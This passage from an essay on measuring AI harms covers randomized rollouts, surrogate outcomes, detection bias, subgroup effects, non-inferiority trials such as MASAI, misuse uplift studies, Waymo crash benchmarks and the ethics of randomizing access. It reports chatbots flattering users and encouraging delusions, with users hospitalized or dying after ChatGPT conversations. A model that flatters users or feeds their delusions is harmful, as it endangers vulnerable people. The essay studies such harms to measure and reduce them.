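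Whether a trial's result applies to later models depends on what caused the effect. If a frozen-version trial finds that a chatbot's memory feature raises distress, and the next model has the same feature, the company has good reason to expect the same harm until it has evidence otherwise. If the harm came from one model's tendency to flatter users, the next model may do more harm or less. The result of a policy trial applies to later models as long as the company keeps developing and checking its updates in much the same way. A new reward signal in training, like the one OpenAI introduced before the April 2025 update, would be a reason to doubt the old result.

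Offline tests can help a company decide when it needs a new trial. Staff could run the version from the trial and its successor on the same simulated conversations and compare how often each encourages a delusion or discourages a user from seeing friends. A large difference would mean that the trial's estimate no longer applies. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the estimate still applies, because offline and live results sometimes disagree, as they did for GPT-5.1.

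The company could also keep the trial going. Each month it could ask a small, randomly chosen share of new users to wait three months for the system, and compare them with the others who signed up that month. This would produce a new estimate for each month's users, though only of harms that appear within three months.

Whatever the design, a published result should include the date and version along with the other details of the estimand. A company might report that offering the March 2026 version to new adult users, instead of making them wait six months, had raised severe distress by 2 per 1,000 as of September. If it reported only that "the chatbot raises distress by 2 per 1,000," readers would reasonably think this described the chatbot they are using now.

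## Which harms to count, and which a rollout cannot measure

A trial can detect a harm only if researchers record it in both groups. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with bipolar disorder that she no longer needs her medication. She stops taking it, becomes manic three weeks later, spends her savings and ends up in hospital. Researchers could count the chatbot's reply, the missed doses, the lost savings or the hospital stay. The reply is the easiest to count, but it matters only because of the harm that followed.

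### From a model's reply to an injury

Researchers can collect data at each step between the model's output and the injury.

| Step | What researchers can count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Conversations that a classifier or reviewer flags | Most bad replies injure nobody |
| The user's behaviour | Survey answers, missed prescriptions, hours of use | People forget, or answer differently because they know they have the AI |
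| A complaint | Reports to the company or a regulator | Many injured people never complain |
| The injury | Medical, financial or police records | Serious injuries are rare, and the records can take months to arrive |

Each step usually has fewer cases than the one before. At the Kenyan clinics, for example, the earlier review found 115 harmful recommendations but no resulting injuries. A trial that counts bad advice therefore needs far fewer people than one that counts injuries, but someone still has to estimate how often bad advice hurts a patient.

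Flagged conversations also cannot be used to compare a chatbot with no chatbot, because the control group has no conversations to flag. Surveys and outside records work for either comparison. The best record depends on the harm. For an AI investment adviser, researchers could compare customers' losses, while for a companion app they might need records of hospital admissions.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later harm

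Some injuries take years to appear, so researchers often use a surrogate, an early measure that they expect to predict the later harm. A surrogate can mislead even if it predicts harm well among existing users, because the AI may also affect the harm in other ways:

effect on injuries = effect on surrogate × injuries caused per unit of surrogate + effect by other routes

Suppose a safety update prevents 40 dangerous replies per 10,000 users, and one in 20 such replies would have caused an injury. That prevents two injuries. But the new version is also so reassuring that some users put off seeing a doctor, which causes three others:

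−40 × 0.05 + 3 = 1 more injury per 10,000 users

A surrogate measure can improve while the harm it stands in for gets worse. Surrogates are most reliable when the path to injury is short and there are few other routes to it, as when an AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. They are least reliable for slow social harms such as isolation. A correlation with the harm isn't enough to make a measure a good surrogate. Late-night chatting, for example, may correlate with distress only because distressed people can't sleep, in which case a midnight cut-off would reduce the chatting without changing the distress.

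Measures of quality can have the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the ability researchers want to measure.

### The Nigerian clinic study

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, measured the same AI assistance in several ways. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients in early 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read comments on it from a large language model (LLM), and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both plans in random order without knowing which was which. A software error initially put the unassisted plan first every time, so the researchers used only the ratings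 from the 491 visits after they fixed it.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the LLM's help reduced that share by only about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval, from 4 points lower to 2 points higher).

Academic physicians who read only the written notes were more impressed. They reviewed 59 cases, which the researchers had selected because the on-site physician considered the first plan especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. These are the results for the same 59 patients:

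| Who judged the plans | Unassisted plans with an error | Assisted plans with an error | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 48% | −16 (−24 to −7) |
| On-site physicians, who had seen the patient | 93% | 90% | −4 (−13 to +6) |

The intervals overlap, so some of this disagreement could be due to chance. The disagreement was clearer when the physicians compared the two plans directly. The academic physicians thought the assisted plan would do less harm in 38% of their reviews and the unassisted plan in 13%. The on-site physicians favored the assisted plan on this measure in 34% of their reviews and the unassisted plan in 41%.

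Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study can't show which group was right, because both were predicting harm. No health worker treated a patient during the study, so there were no patient outcomes to check the predictions against.

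Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The LLM led workers to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each was positive. These numbers are small, but the LLM also hardly changed the share of patients whose planned treatment didn't match their test results. A company that relied on users' opinions or a review of the notes would probably have called the tool a success.

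### Unequal detection

AI systems keep logs, which makes harm easier to find among people who use them. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people in each group of a trial have a mental health crisis, so the chatbot has no effect. The company searches its users' conversations and finds 8 of the 10 crises. In the group still waiting for access, it relies on people to report a crisis and learns of only 5. The chatbot would seem to cause 3 extra crises per 1,000 people.

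Unequal detection can also hide harm. If users tell the chatbot about their problems instead of calling a helpline, a trial that counts helpline calls will make the chatbot look protective.

One remedy is blinded adjudication, in which experts decide whether each reported event meets a fixed definition without knowing which group the person was in. Staff first have to remove any mention of the AI from the file, which is difficult. The on-site physicians in Nigeria guessed which plan the LLM had helped with somewhat better than chance, and they tended to favour the plan they believed it was. Abaluck and colleagues recorded these guesses, and adjusting for them barely changed the results. Other trials could also record such guesses and adjust for them.

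Blinding prevents bias in judging events, but it can't recover events that nobody reported. In the example, a perfectly blinded committee would confirm 8 crises in one group and 5 in the other. Researchers also need to search equally hard in both groups, preferably by collecting outcomes outside the product. They can phone everyone on the same schedule, as the researchers in Kenya did, or use hospital records written by staff who don't know about the trial. Even hospital visits can mislead if the chatbot sends more people to the emergency department as a precaution. Deaths and laboratory results are less prone to this problem.

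### Why a prevalence is not an effect

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

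These figures are prevalences, the share of people who show a sign during some period, so they leave open what that share would have been without ChatGPT. The invented figures below, per million users, are all consistent with a prevalence of 0.07%:

| If ChatGPT | Show signs with ChatGPT | Would have shown signs without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes crises | 700 | 400 | 300 more |
| has no effect | 700 | 700 | None |
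| prevents crises | 700 | 900 | 200 fewer |

We couldn't tell which row is right by comparing 0.07% with the rate of psychosis in the general population. Signs in a week's messages are not diagnoses, and people in a crisis may be more or less likely than others to talk to a chatbot.

False positives can also distort comparisons between versions. OpenAI says it has to accept some to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 500 in a million users are in crisis, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 0.03% of everyone else. It flags 400 people correctly and 300 wrongly, which gives the same 0.07%. If a new version of the chatbot doubled the number of real crises, the classifier would flag 1,100 people, an increase of only 57%. If the new version instead doubled the false positives by getting people to write more, the number of flagged users would rise by 43% even though the number of real crises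 hadn't changed.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The estimate covers only the model's responses, and the update's effect on users' health is unknown. OpenAI warns that future estimates may not be comparable with these because its definitions and methods will change. A trial can avoid this problem by running one version of the classifier on both groups over the same dates.

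### How an average can hide serious harm

OpenAI concluded in 2025 that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died.

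A trial that reported only the average could easily miss a harm like this. Suppose a more encouraging chatbot slightly helps most people but is dangerous for the 1% most prone to delusions. The invented figures below are cases of severe distress in two groups of 100,000 users.

| | Users in each group | Cases with the old version | Cases with the new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most prone to delusions | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 more |
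| Everyone else | 99,000 | 990 | 891 | 99 fewer |
| All users | 100,000 | 1,090 | 1,091 | 1 more |

The new version doubles the rate among vulnerable users, from 10% to 20%. But the overall difference is practically zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 per 1,000 either way, so the company would feel confident that the new version was harmless. Analysed separately, the 1,000 vulnerable users in each group are enough to show the harm clearly, with an interval from about 7 to 13 percentage points.

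To measure how a new version affects vulnerable users, the company has to identify them before the random draw, for example with a questionnaire. It can't define them by something the new version might change, such as how much they use it, because the two groups would no longer be comparable. It can also recruit extra vulnerable users to make the estimate more precise. If nobody knows who is vulnerable, researchers can still compare the spread of distress scores in the two groups. A version that helps some people and harms others will often widen the spread even if the average stays the same.

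Testing many subgroups, like testing many outcomes, produces false alarms, and the standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for lenient corrections in studies of dangerous capabilities, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and for publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. Lenient corrections also suit subgroup tests in a rollout if the company treats a worrying result as a reason to run a second trial.

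### Non-inferiority margins and the MASAI trial

No trial can show that a system does exactly zero harm, so researchers compare the result with a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they agreed beforehand to tolerate. The system passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

The Swedish MASAI trial used this method to test AI in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Using one reader saves work, but a lone radiologist might miss cancers that a second would have caught.

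The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.20.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

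AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer nevertheless reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with an 18% increase, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

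The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By a rough calculation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. The evidence for safety is still good, because the estimated rate of interval cancers was lower with AI.

MASAI also shows the value of waiting for a later outcome. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Together with the interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is about 76 more with AI, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The number of cancers found at screening is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous ones AI caught in time.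 Interval cancers are also a surrogate, for deaths, which would take much longer to count.

A margin is partly a value judgment. Accepting up to 20% more interval cancers may be reasonable if AI frees radiologists for other patients, but few people would accept 20% more suicides for a more enjoyable chatbot. Lowering the margin from 20% to 10% would require nearly four times as many women in the trial, if the AI truly made no difference. Tolerated harms can also add up, as in a series of A/B tests. If each of four successive systems were 20% worse than the one before, the last would have about twice the original rate of harm.

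The Kenyan tool would have passed a test with a 20% margin on treatment failure but not on deaths and hospitalizations, though a test whose margin is chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence.

### What a rollout cannot measure

Catastrophes are the clearest example of harms that a rollout cannot measure. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, people in both groups would fall ill, so the difference between the groups would show little. Nobody should wait for a catastrophe to measure its effects, and the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. If the risk is the same each year and independent across years, one year without a catastrophe rules out only annual risks above 95%, at 95% confidence. Ten such years rule out only annual risks above about 26%.

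A rollout can also miss misuse when most of the victims are in neither group. Suppose 50 fraudsters get early access to an AI system and each uses it to defraud 200 strangers. If the 10,000 victims are spread evenly across the population and each trial group contains 1% of it, about 100 victims will be in each group and the measured effect will be close to zero. The company could instead count attempted fraud by its users, but it would count only the attempts it detected, and a fraudster in the waiting group could get access by opening another account.

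Effects on whole societies also cancel out when people with the system are compared with people without it. If AI-generated articles make people less willing to believe real news, they do so in both groups, because people without the system read them too. Randomizing by country would help in principle, but there are few countries, they differ greatly, and news crosses borders.

Openly released models pose a more practical problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them. The developer can't keep the model from a control group or take it back if the results are bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with open-source deepfake tools, which people had copied thousands of times before any authority could act. By contrast, Uber suspended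 all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018. A developer could run a trial on its own servers before publishing the weights, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards, so the trial might not predict what they do with it.

### Human uplift studies

To study dangerous misuse, researchers can run a human uplift study, which measures how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. They typically assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it, then compare how well the groups do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-only condition helps show whether participants add anything to the model's answer.

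They propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 30% of people complete a task with AI and 10% without, the uplift ratio is 3. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. But a single success with AI, which could be luck, would give the same infinite ratio as 40 successes, so a report should also give the number of successes.

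Many uplift studies are too small to rule out a worrying effect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If a study has 55 people in each group and 10% succeed without AI, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate to about 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, which is similar to using a non-inferiority margin.

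Even a large study has to use substitutes for real attackers and their tasks. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may differ. They also can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so participants attempt a safe task that resembles part of the process. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones. But their example of an adequate standard, an R² above 0.25, would allow a proxy that leaves almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers usually test only a few routes to an attack, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

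Uplift is also only part of the risk:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Suppose AI doubles an attack's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and attempts rise from 10 to 40 a year because attacks look easier. Expected successes would rise eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, but an uplift study would measure only the doubled chance of success.

### Incident data and natural experiments

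Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already happened, including harm to people who never used the AI. They are useful for finding problems nobody thought to test for, but the number of reports also depends on how many people use a system and how closely journalists follow it. If reports double while use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third.

Abraham and colleagues checked one such database, the AI Incident Database, against the crash reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in media coverage barely raised it. The California data also include miles driven. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat over four years, while incidents per mile seemed to fall, though the decline could be chance. Most AI systems have no public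 equivalent of mileage, so even this rough check would be impossible for them.

Natural experiments come closer to a randomized rollout. They use differences in access that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so researchers could compare people who got it early with people who got it late. This works if, say, a server shortage delayed access in some regions where outcomes would otherwise have followed similar trends, but not if the company started where it expected the fewest problems. Researchers can check whether the regions had similar trends beforehand, but they can't check every difference. Like a randomized rollout, the comparison also misses effects shared by both groups, because they cancel out.

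### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

A company can also compare its system's record with a benchmark, an estimate of how often the same harm happens without the system. The robotaxi company Waymo does this for crashes. According to its *Safety Impact*, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77.

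Nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo, so the result depends on how good the benchmark is. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched human crashes and mileage to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. Waymo's current benchmark also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

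Detection is unequal here too, because Waymo has to report even minor contact if it allegedly causes damage or injury, while an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for this. The conclusion doesn't depend on that adjustment, since without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. But the adjustment is a national estimate, and reporting may vary between cities. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

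These problems matter less because the difference is so large. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers. If the apparent reduction were 10%, an error in the mix of day and night driving could explain all of it, and only a randomized trial would be convincing. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, but the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so much of the variation in the reported reductions comes from the benchmark.

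Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't rely on the company's own crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison covering 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

Some companies don't publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, which requires only data on the crashes. This can show which situations a system handles relatively badly, but not whether it crashes more overall, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

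A crash rate per mile also leaves out changes in how far people travel and what transport they use. A robotaxi that crashes less often per mile than a human driver reduces the risk for someone who would otherwise have driven, but may increase it for someone who would otherwise have taken a train.

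## Ethical objections to randomizing access

Critics object that a randomized rollout gives some people a system that may hurt them and makes others wait for one that may help them. They also object when companies experiment on customers for their own purposes or affect people who never signed up. But releasing a product to everyone at once also exposes people to unknown risks, usually without asking them. To judge each objection, we have to ask how much of it would also apply to a launch without randomization.

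### Exposure without consent

Suppose the company in the memory trial never tells its 20,000 users about the experiment. A critic could argue that research should not expose people to a risk of serious harm without their consent, and that accepting a chatbot's terms of service is not consent to a study of whether the chatbot causes severe distress. If the critic is right, the company has wronged all 10,000 people it offered memory, including those who were never distressed.

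*The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) sets out 15 recommendations for trials that randomize groups. It requires consent to be informed, voluntary and considered. Users who click to accept a long page of terms have hardly given informed or considered consent.

The company's best reply is that it was about to offer memory to all 20,000 users. If memory adds 3 cases of distress per 1,000 people, as in the earlier example, a full launch would have caused 60 extra cases in the first month, while the trial causes 30 because only half the users get memory. The trial exposes nobody to a risk they would otherwise have avoided, and it spares half the users that risk for a month.

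This reply depends on the launch plan being real. If managers were undecided and approved the trial because it was only a test, the trial is the reason that 10,000 people got the feature. The reply also doesn't justify the questionnaires about distress or the searches of hospital records, which happen only because of the trial and need their own justification. Nor does it excuse a launch that would have been reckless, because offering the feature to only half of the users would still be reckless.

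### Equipoise when the launch will happen anyway

The usual justification for assigning people to the arms of a trial at random is equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which arm is better for them. If experts already know that one arm is worse, researchers cannot justify assigning anyone to it.

The Ottawa Statement places this uncertainty in the relevant community of experts, so neither one product manager's enthusiasm nor a company's decision to launch ends it. Managers release products for many reasons, including revenue, and may never have looked into user distress. The uncertainty remains if well-informed people outside the company, weighing the convenience of memory against its possible effects on mental health, would disagree about whether users are better off with it.

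Experts can also be confident that something works in general but unsure whether it works in a particular place. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* calls this contextual equipoise. A diagnostic model that does well on prepared cases may do badly in a busy clinic where staff ignore its warnings.

Equipoise can hold for most users but not for all. If offline tests show that a new version regularly encourages delusions, a company should not assign people prone to delusions to it, even if the effect on everyone else is unknown. This limits the earlier advice to recruit additional vulnerable users, who would provide the most useful evidence about the harm but would bear most of the risk. A company could defend recruiting them only while experts were uncertain about the effect on them in particular, and only with individual consent and close monitoring.

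Some researchers think equipoise is the wrong test for a programme that will go ahead regardless. Watson, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions*, argue that people are responsible only for what they control. In their example, the US government invited states to make some people work in exchange for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians' groups expected this to harm patients, so equipoise was arguably absent. But the policy was going ahead anyway, and studying it could show how much harm it did.

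Watson and colleagues propose asking whether a programme would proceed in the same way if nobody evaluated it. They describe a case in Malawi, where the charity Partners In Health had already planned to introduce a new community health worker programme in stages across six sites. The charity chose a random order to avoid any appearance of favouritism, and the researchers did the random draw and analysed the results.

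Weijer and Taljaard (2019), in *Unnatural experiments*, think such cases are rare, though they accept that Oregon's health insurance lottery was one. In 2008 the state could not afford to cover everyone on its waiting list, so it drew 30,000 names, and researchers later compared winners with losers. In Mexico, by contrast, researchers and officials together randomized 74 matched pairs of areas and gave one area in each pair a health insurance programme and better clinics, so the study design determined who went without. Weijer and Taljaard (2020), in *Ottawa Statement does not impede randomised evaluation of government health programmes*, add that an ethics committee exists to protect participants from every part of a study, whoever controls it.

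Most AI rollouts would probably fail Watson and colleagues' test, which requires a rollout to proceed as it would have without the study. A company fails it if it could turn on a memory feature for everyone at once but makes half its users wait so that it can compare the two halves. Watson and colleagues also assume that different people run and evaluate the programme, but inside a company both usually answer to the same executives. Their argument works better for an outside academic who studies a launch that the company had already staggered at random, perhaps because it was short of servers.

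Experts can therefore be in equipoise about a system that a company already plans to launch, but the plan doesn't remove the need for equipoise. The company still has to explain why experts are uncertain and keep checking that they are as results arrive, which is one reason trials have stopping rules.

### Withholding a benefit

The people who have to wait for access may also have a complaint. If the system helps, and the company could have given it to them, the trial has made them worse off in order to learn something. The Ottawa Statement forbids depriving a control group of effective care or programmes that its members would have had without the trial.

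Making some people wait for a system does not necessarily deprive them of a benefit, because nobody yet knows whether it is effective. Under this uncertainty, called equipoise, the people who wait are as likely to end up better off as worse off. The possible harm also depends on the system. Waiting a month for a chatbot to remember personal details does very little harm, while waiting a year for a tool that catches missed diagnoses could lead to a death.

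The objection to making a control group wait for access gets stronger as a trial goes on. Once the trial has shown a clear and important benefit, the company can't justify prolonging the wait to make the estimate more precise. This is a particular problem for long-term holdbacks.

### Whether a stepped wedge is fairer

Researchers often choose a stepped wedge trial because everyone eventually gets the intervention. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (2015) reviewed 31 reports and protocols from 2010 to 2014, and 13 gave this reason along with a belief that the intervention would help. But if it is wrong to deprive people of an effective intervention, researchers need to explain why it is acceptable to withhold it for six months, and the review found no good explanation. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* similarly warns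 that without equipoise, wanting to measure the effect does not justify the delay.

The promise that every clinic will eventually get the system is also attractive only if the system turns out to be good. Suppose six clinics each see 1,000 patients a month. In a seven-month stepped wedge, one clinic switches to an AI system at the start of each month from the second onward. In a parallel trial, three clinics have the system for all seven months. After either trial, the researchers need two months to analyse the results, and no clinic starts or stops using the system during that time.

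| | Stepped wedge | Parallel trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen with AI during the trial | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Patients seen with AI during the analysis | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Extra injuries if AI adds 3 per 1,000 | 99 | 81 |
| Injuries prevented if AI prevents 3 per 1,000 | 99 | 81 |

A stepped wedge rollout, which eventually gives every group access, does more good than a trial with a permanent control group if the system helps, and more harm if it hurts. Someone who is truly uncertain whether it helps or hurts therefore has no reason to call the stepped wedge fairer. Being sure that the system helps is a reason to prefer it, but anyone who is sure of that has to explain why the system should be withheld from a control group at all.

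The organizers of a parallel trial can also promise the control group the system later if the results are good. That seems better than promising it whatever the results, but the money may have run out or the staff moved on by the time the results arrive. A stepped wedge guarantees delivery, although some patients will leave a clinic before its turn comes. Its organizers could also halt the rollout partway if early results were bad, to protect the clinics still waiting.

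The best argument for randomizing a rollout applies when an organization has to introduce something in stages anyway. Someone has to go last, a lottery is a fair way to choose, and the random order makes a better evaluation possible. This argument appeared in only one of the 31 reports and protocols. It applies to an AI tool that needs staff training at every clinic, but hardly at all to a feature the company can switch on remotely.

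### Users as means to a company's ends

Another objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. On one reading, a company does this when it makes people serve a purpose they have no reason to share, without giving them a chance to refuse. Many A/B tests fit that description. For example, a company may use people's visits to choose the most habit-forming version of a chatbot, which does nothing for those people.

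A safety trial is easier to defend because users, including those still waiting for the product, have good reason to want to know whether it makes people ill. It would also be odd to condemn a company for measuring harm when it could release the same product without measuring anything. Watson and colleagues make a similar complaint about public policy, where officials often have more freedom to introduce a policy than to study its effects.

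However, this defence of randomizing access holds only if users benefit from what the company learns. If the company withholds an unwelcome result or launches despite it, users have taken part in a risky experiment that benefited only the company. Users cannot check the company's intentions afterward, so before the trial starts it should register the trial, promise to publish the result and state how much harm would stop the launch.

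### People who never agreed

Even if every user consents, a trial can harm other people through the spillovers described earlier, such as errors in shared reports. Those people bear some of the risk without having been asked for their consent.

The usual reply is that no activity could go ahead if everyone it might affect had a veto. Under the Ottawa Statement, people are research participants only if they are the intended recipients of an intervention, if it directly targets their surroundings, or if researchers collect data about them by interacting with them or obtaining their identifiable private information. Patients whose doctor attends a training course as part of a trial are not participants merely because they are patients, since the doctor still has a duty to act in their interests.

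By these criteria, a friend of someone with the memory feature is not a participant. But if the company sends the friend a questionnaire to find out whether harm is spreading, the friend becomes a participant and the company needs their consent. A company could therefore avoid asking bystanders for consent by never checking whether it had harmed them, but this would show them little respect.

When the company can't ask bystanders individually, it can consult the groups they belong to. Weijer and colleagues recommend consulting communities whose interests a trial may substantially affect, and getting permission from someone with legitimate authority over the group. An employer, for example, could permit a trial in its offices but can't consent on behalf of its staff, who may find it hard to refuse something their manager has approved. When a company randomizes whole cities or regions, it may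 be unclear who has that authority.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Public reactions affect whether companies run experiments and whether they admit to it, though they don't settle whether an experiment is ethical. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people may rate an experiment as less appropriate than imposing either of the policies it compares.

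Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes the 16 studies, in which 5,873 participants read about a leader trying to achieve a goal. The leader imposed policy A on everyone, imposed policy B on everyone, or ran an experiment to compare them. Each participant rated one of these three decisions, chosen at random. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to remember how to prevent deadly infections, and could use posters, badges or an experiment comparing the two.

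Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that a low average rating for the experiment does not prove that anyone dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that might serve either is unacceptable to 60%, even though these people object only to one of the desserts.

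The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues' participants had each rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the average rating of the less-liked policy. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, found an average correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and paired the original policy ratings to match that correlation. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less acceptable policies 3.44, or 3.51 with an assumed correlation of 0.5. Either way, there is no sign of an extra dislike of experiments in those seven scenarios.

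*Critical Condition*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports six studies that reached a similar conclusion about companies. When people accepted all the policy changes, they also accepted an experiment testing them, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

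The aversion to experiments remained in two of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to the scenarios' wording. In one, the hospital director who runs the experiment knows of two ways to prevent deaths and withholds one from each doctor for no stated reason. In the other, about blood pressure drugs, only the doctor who runs an experiment seems unsure how to treat patients.

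In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had the same people judge both policies and the experiment. Many still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies, which the dessert example can't explain. The wording could still matter, because the doctor sounds just as unsure when everyone is asked about all three options. Some people probably dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the situation.

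In a safety rollout, users' objections to the feature being tested may be a bigger problem for the company than their objections to randomization. The company runs the trial because it suspects the feature might cause distress. Users who learn this may object to receiving the feature at all, and explaining the benefits of randomization won't answer that objection.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

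For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed some users' News Feeds to test whether emotions spread through posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014. The journal's editor, Verma, soon attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) to the paper.

The experiment included 689,003 people. Facebook hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and slightly more negative ones. The average effect was tiny, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone became seriously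 distressed. The only requirement they mention for taking part is viewing Facebook in English, so there is no sign that they excluded teenagers.

Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints about Facebook's experiment, that users had agreed to nothing beyond the company's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. The researchers wrote that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent, but Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reports that Facebook changed that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. One scholar thought an ethics board would probably have approved it.

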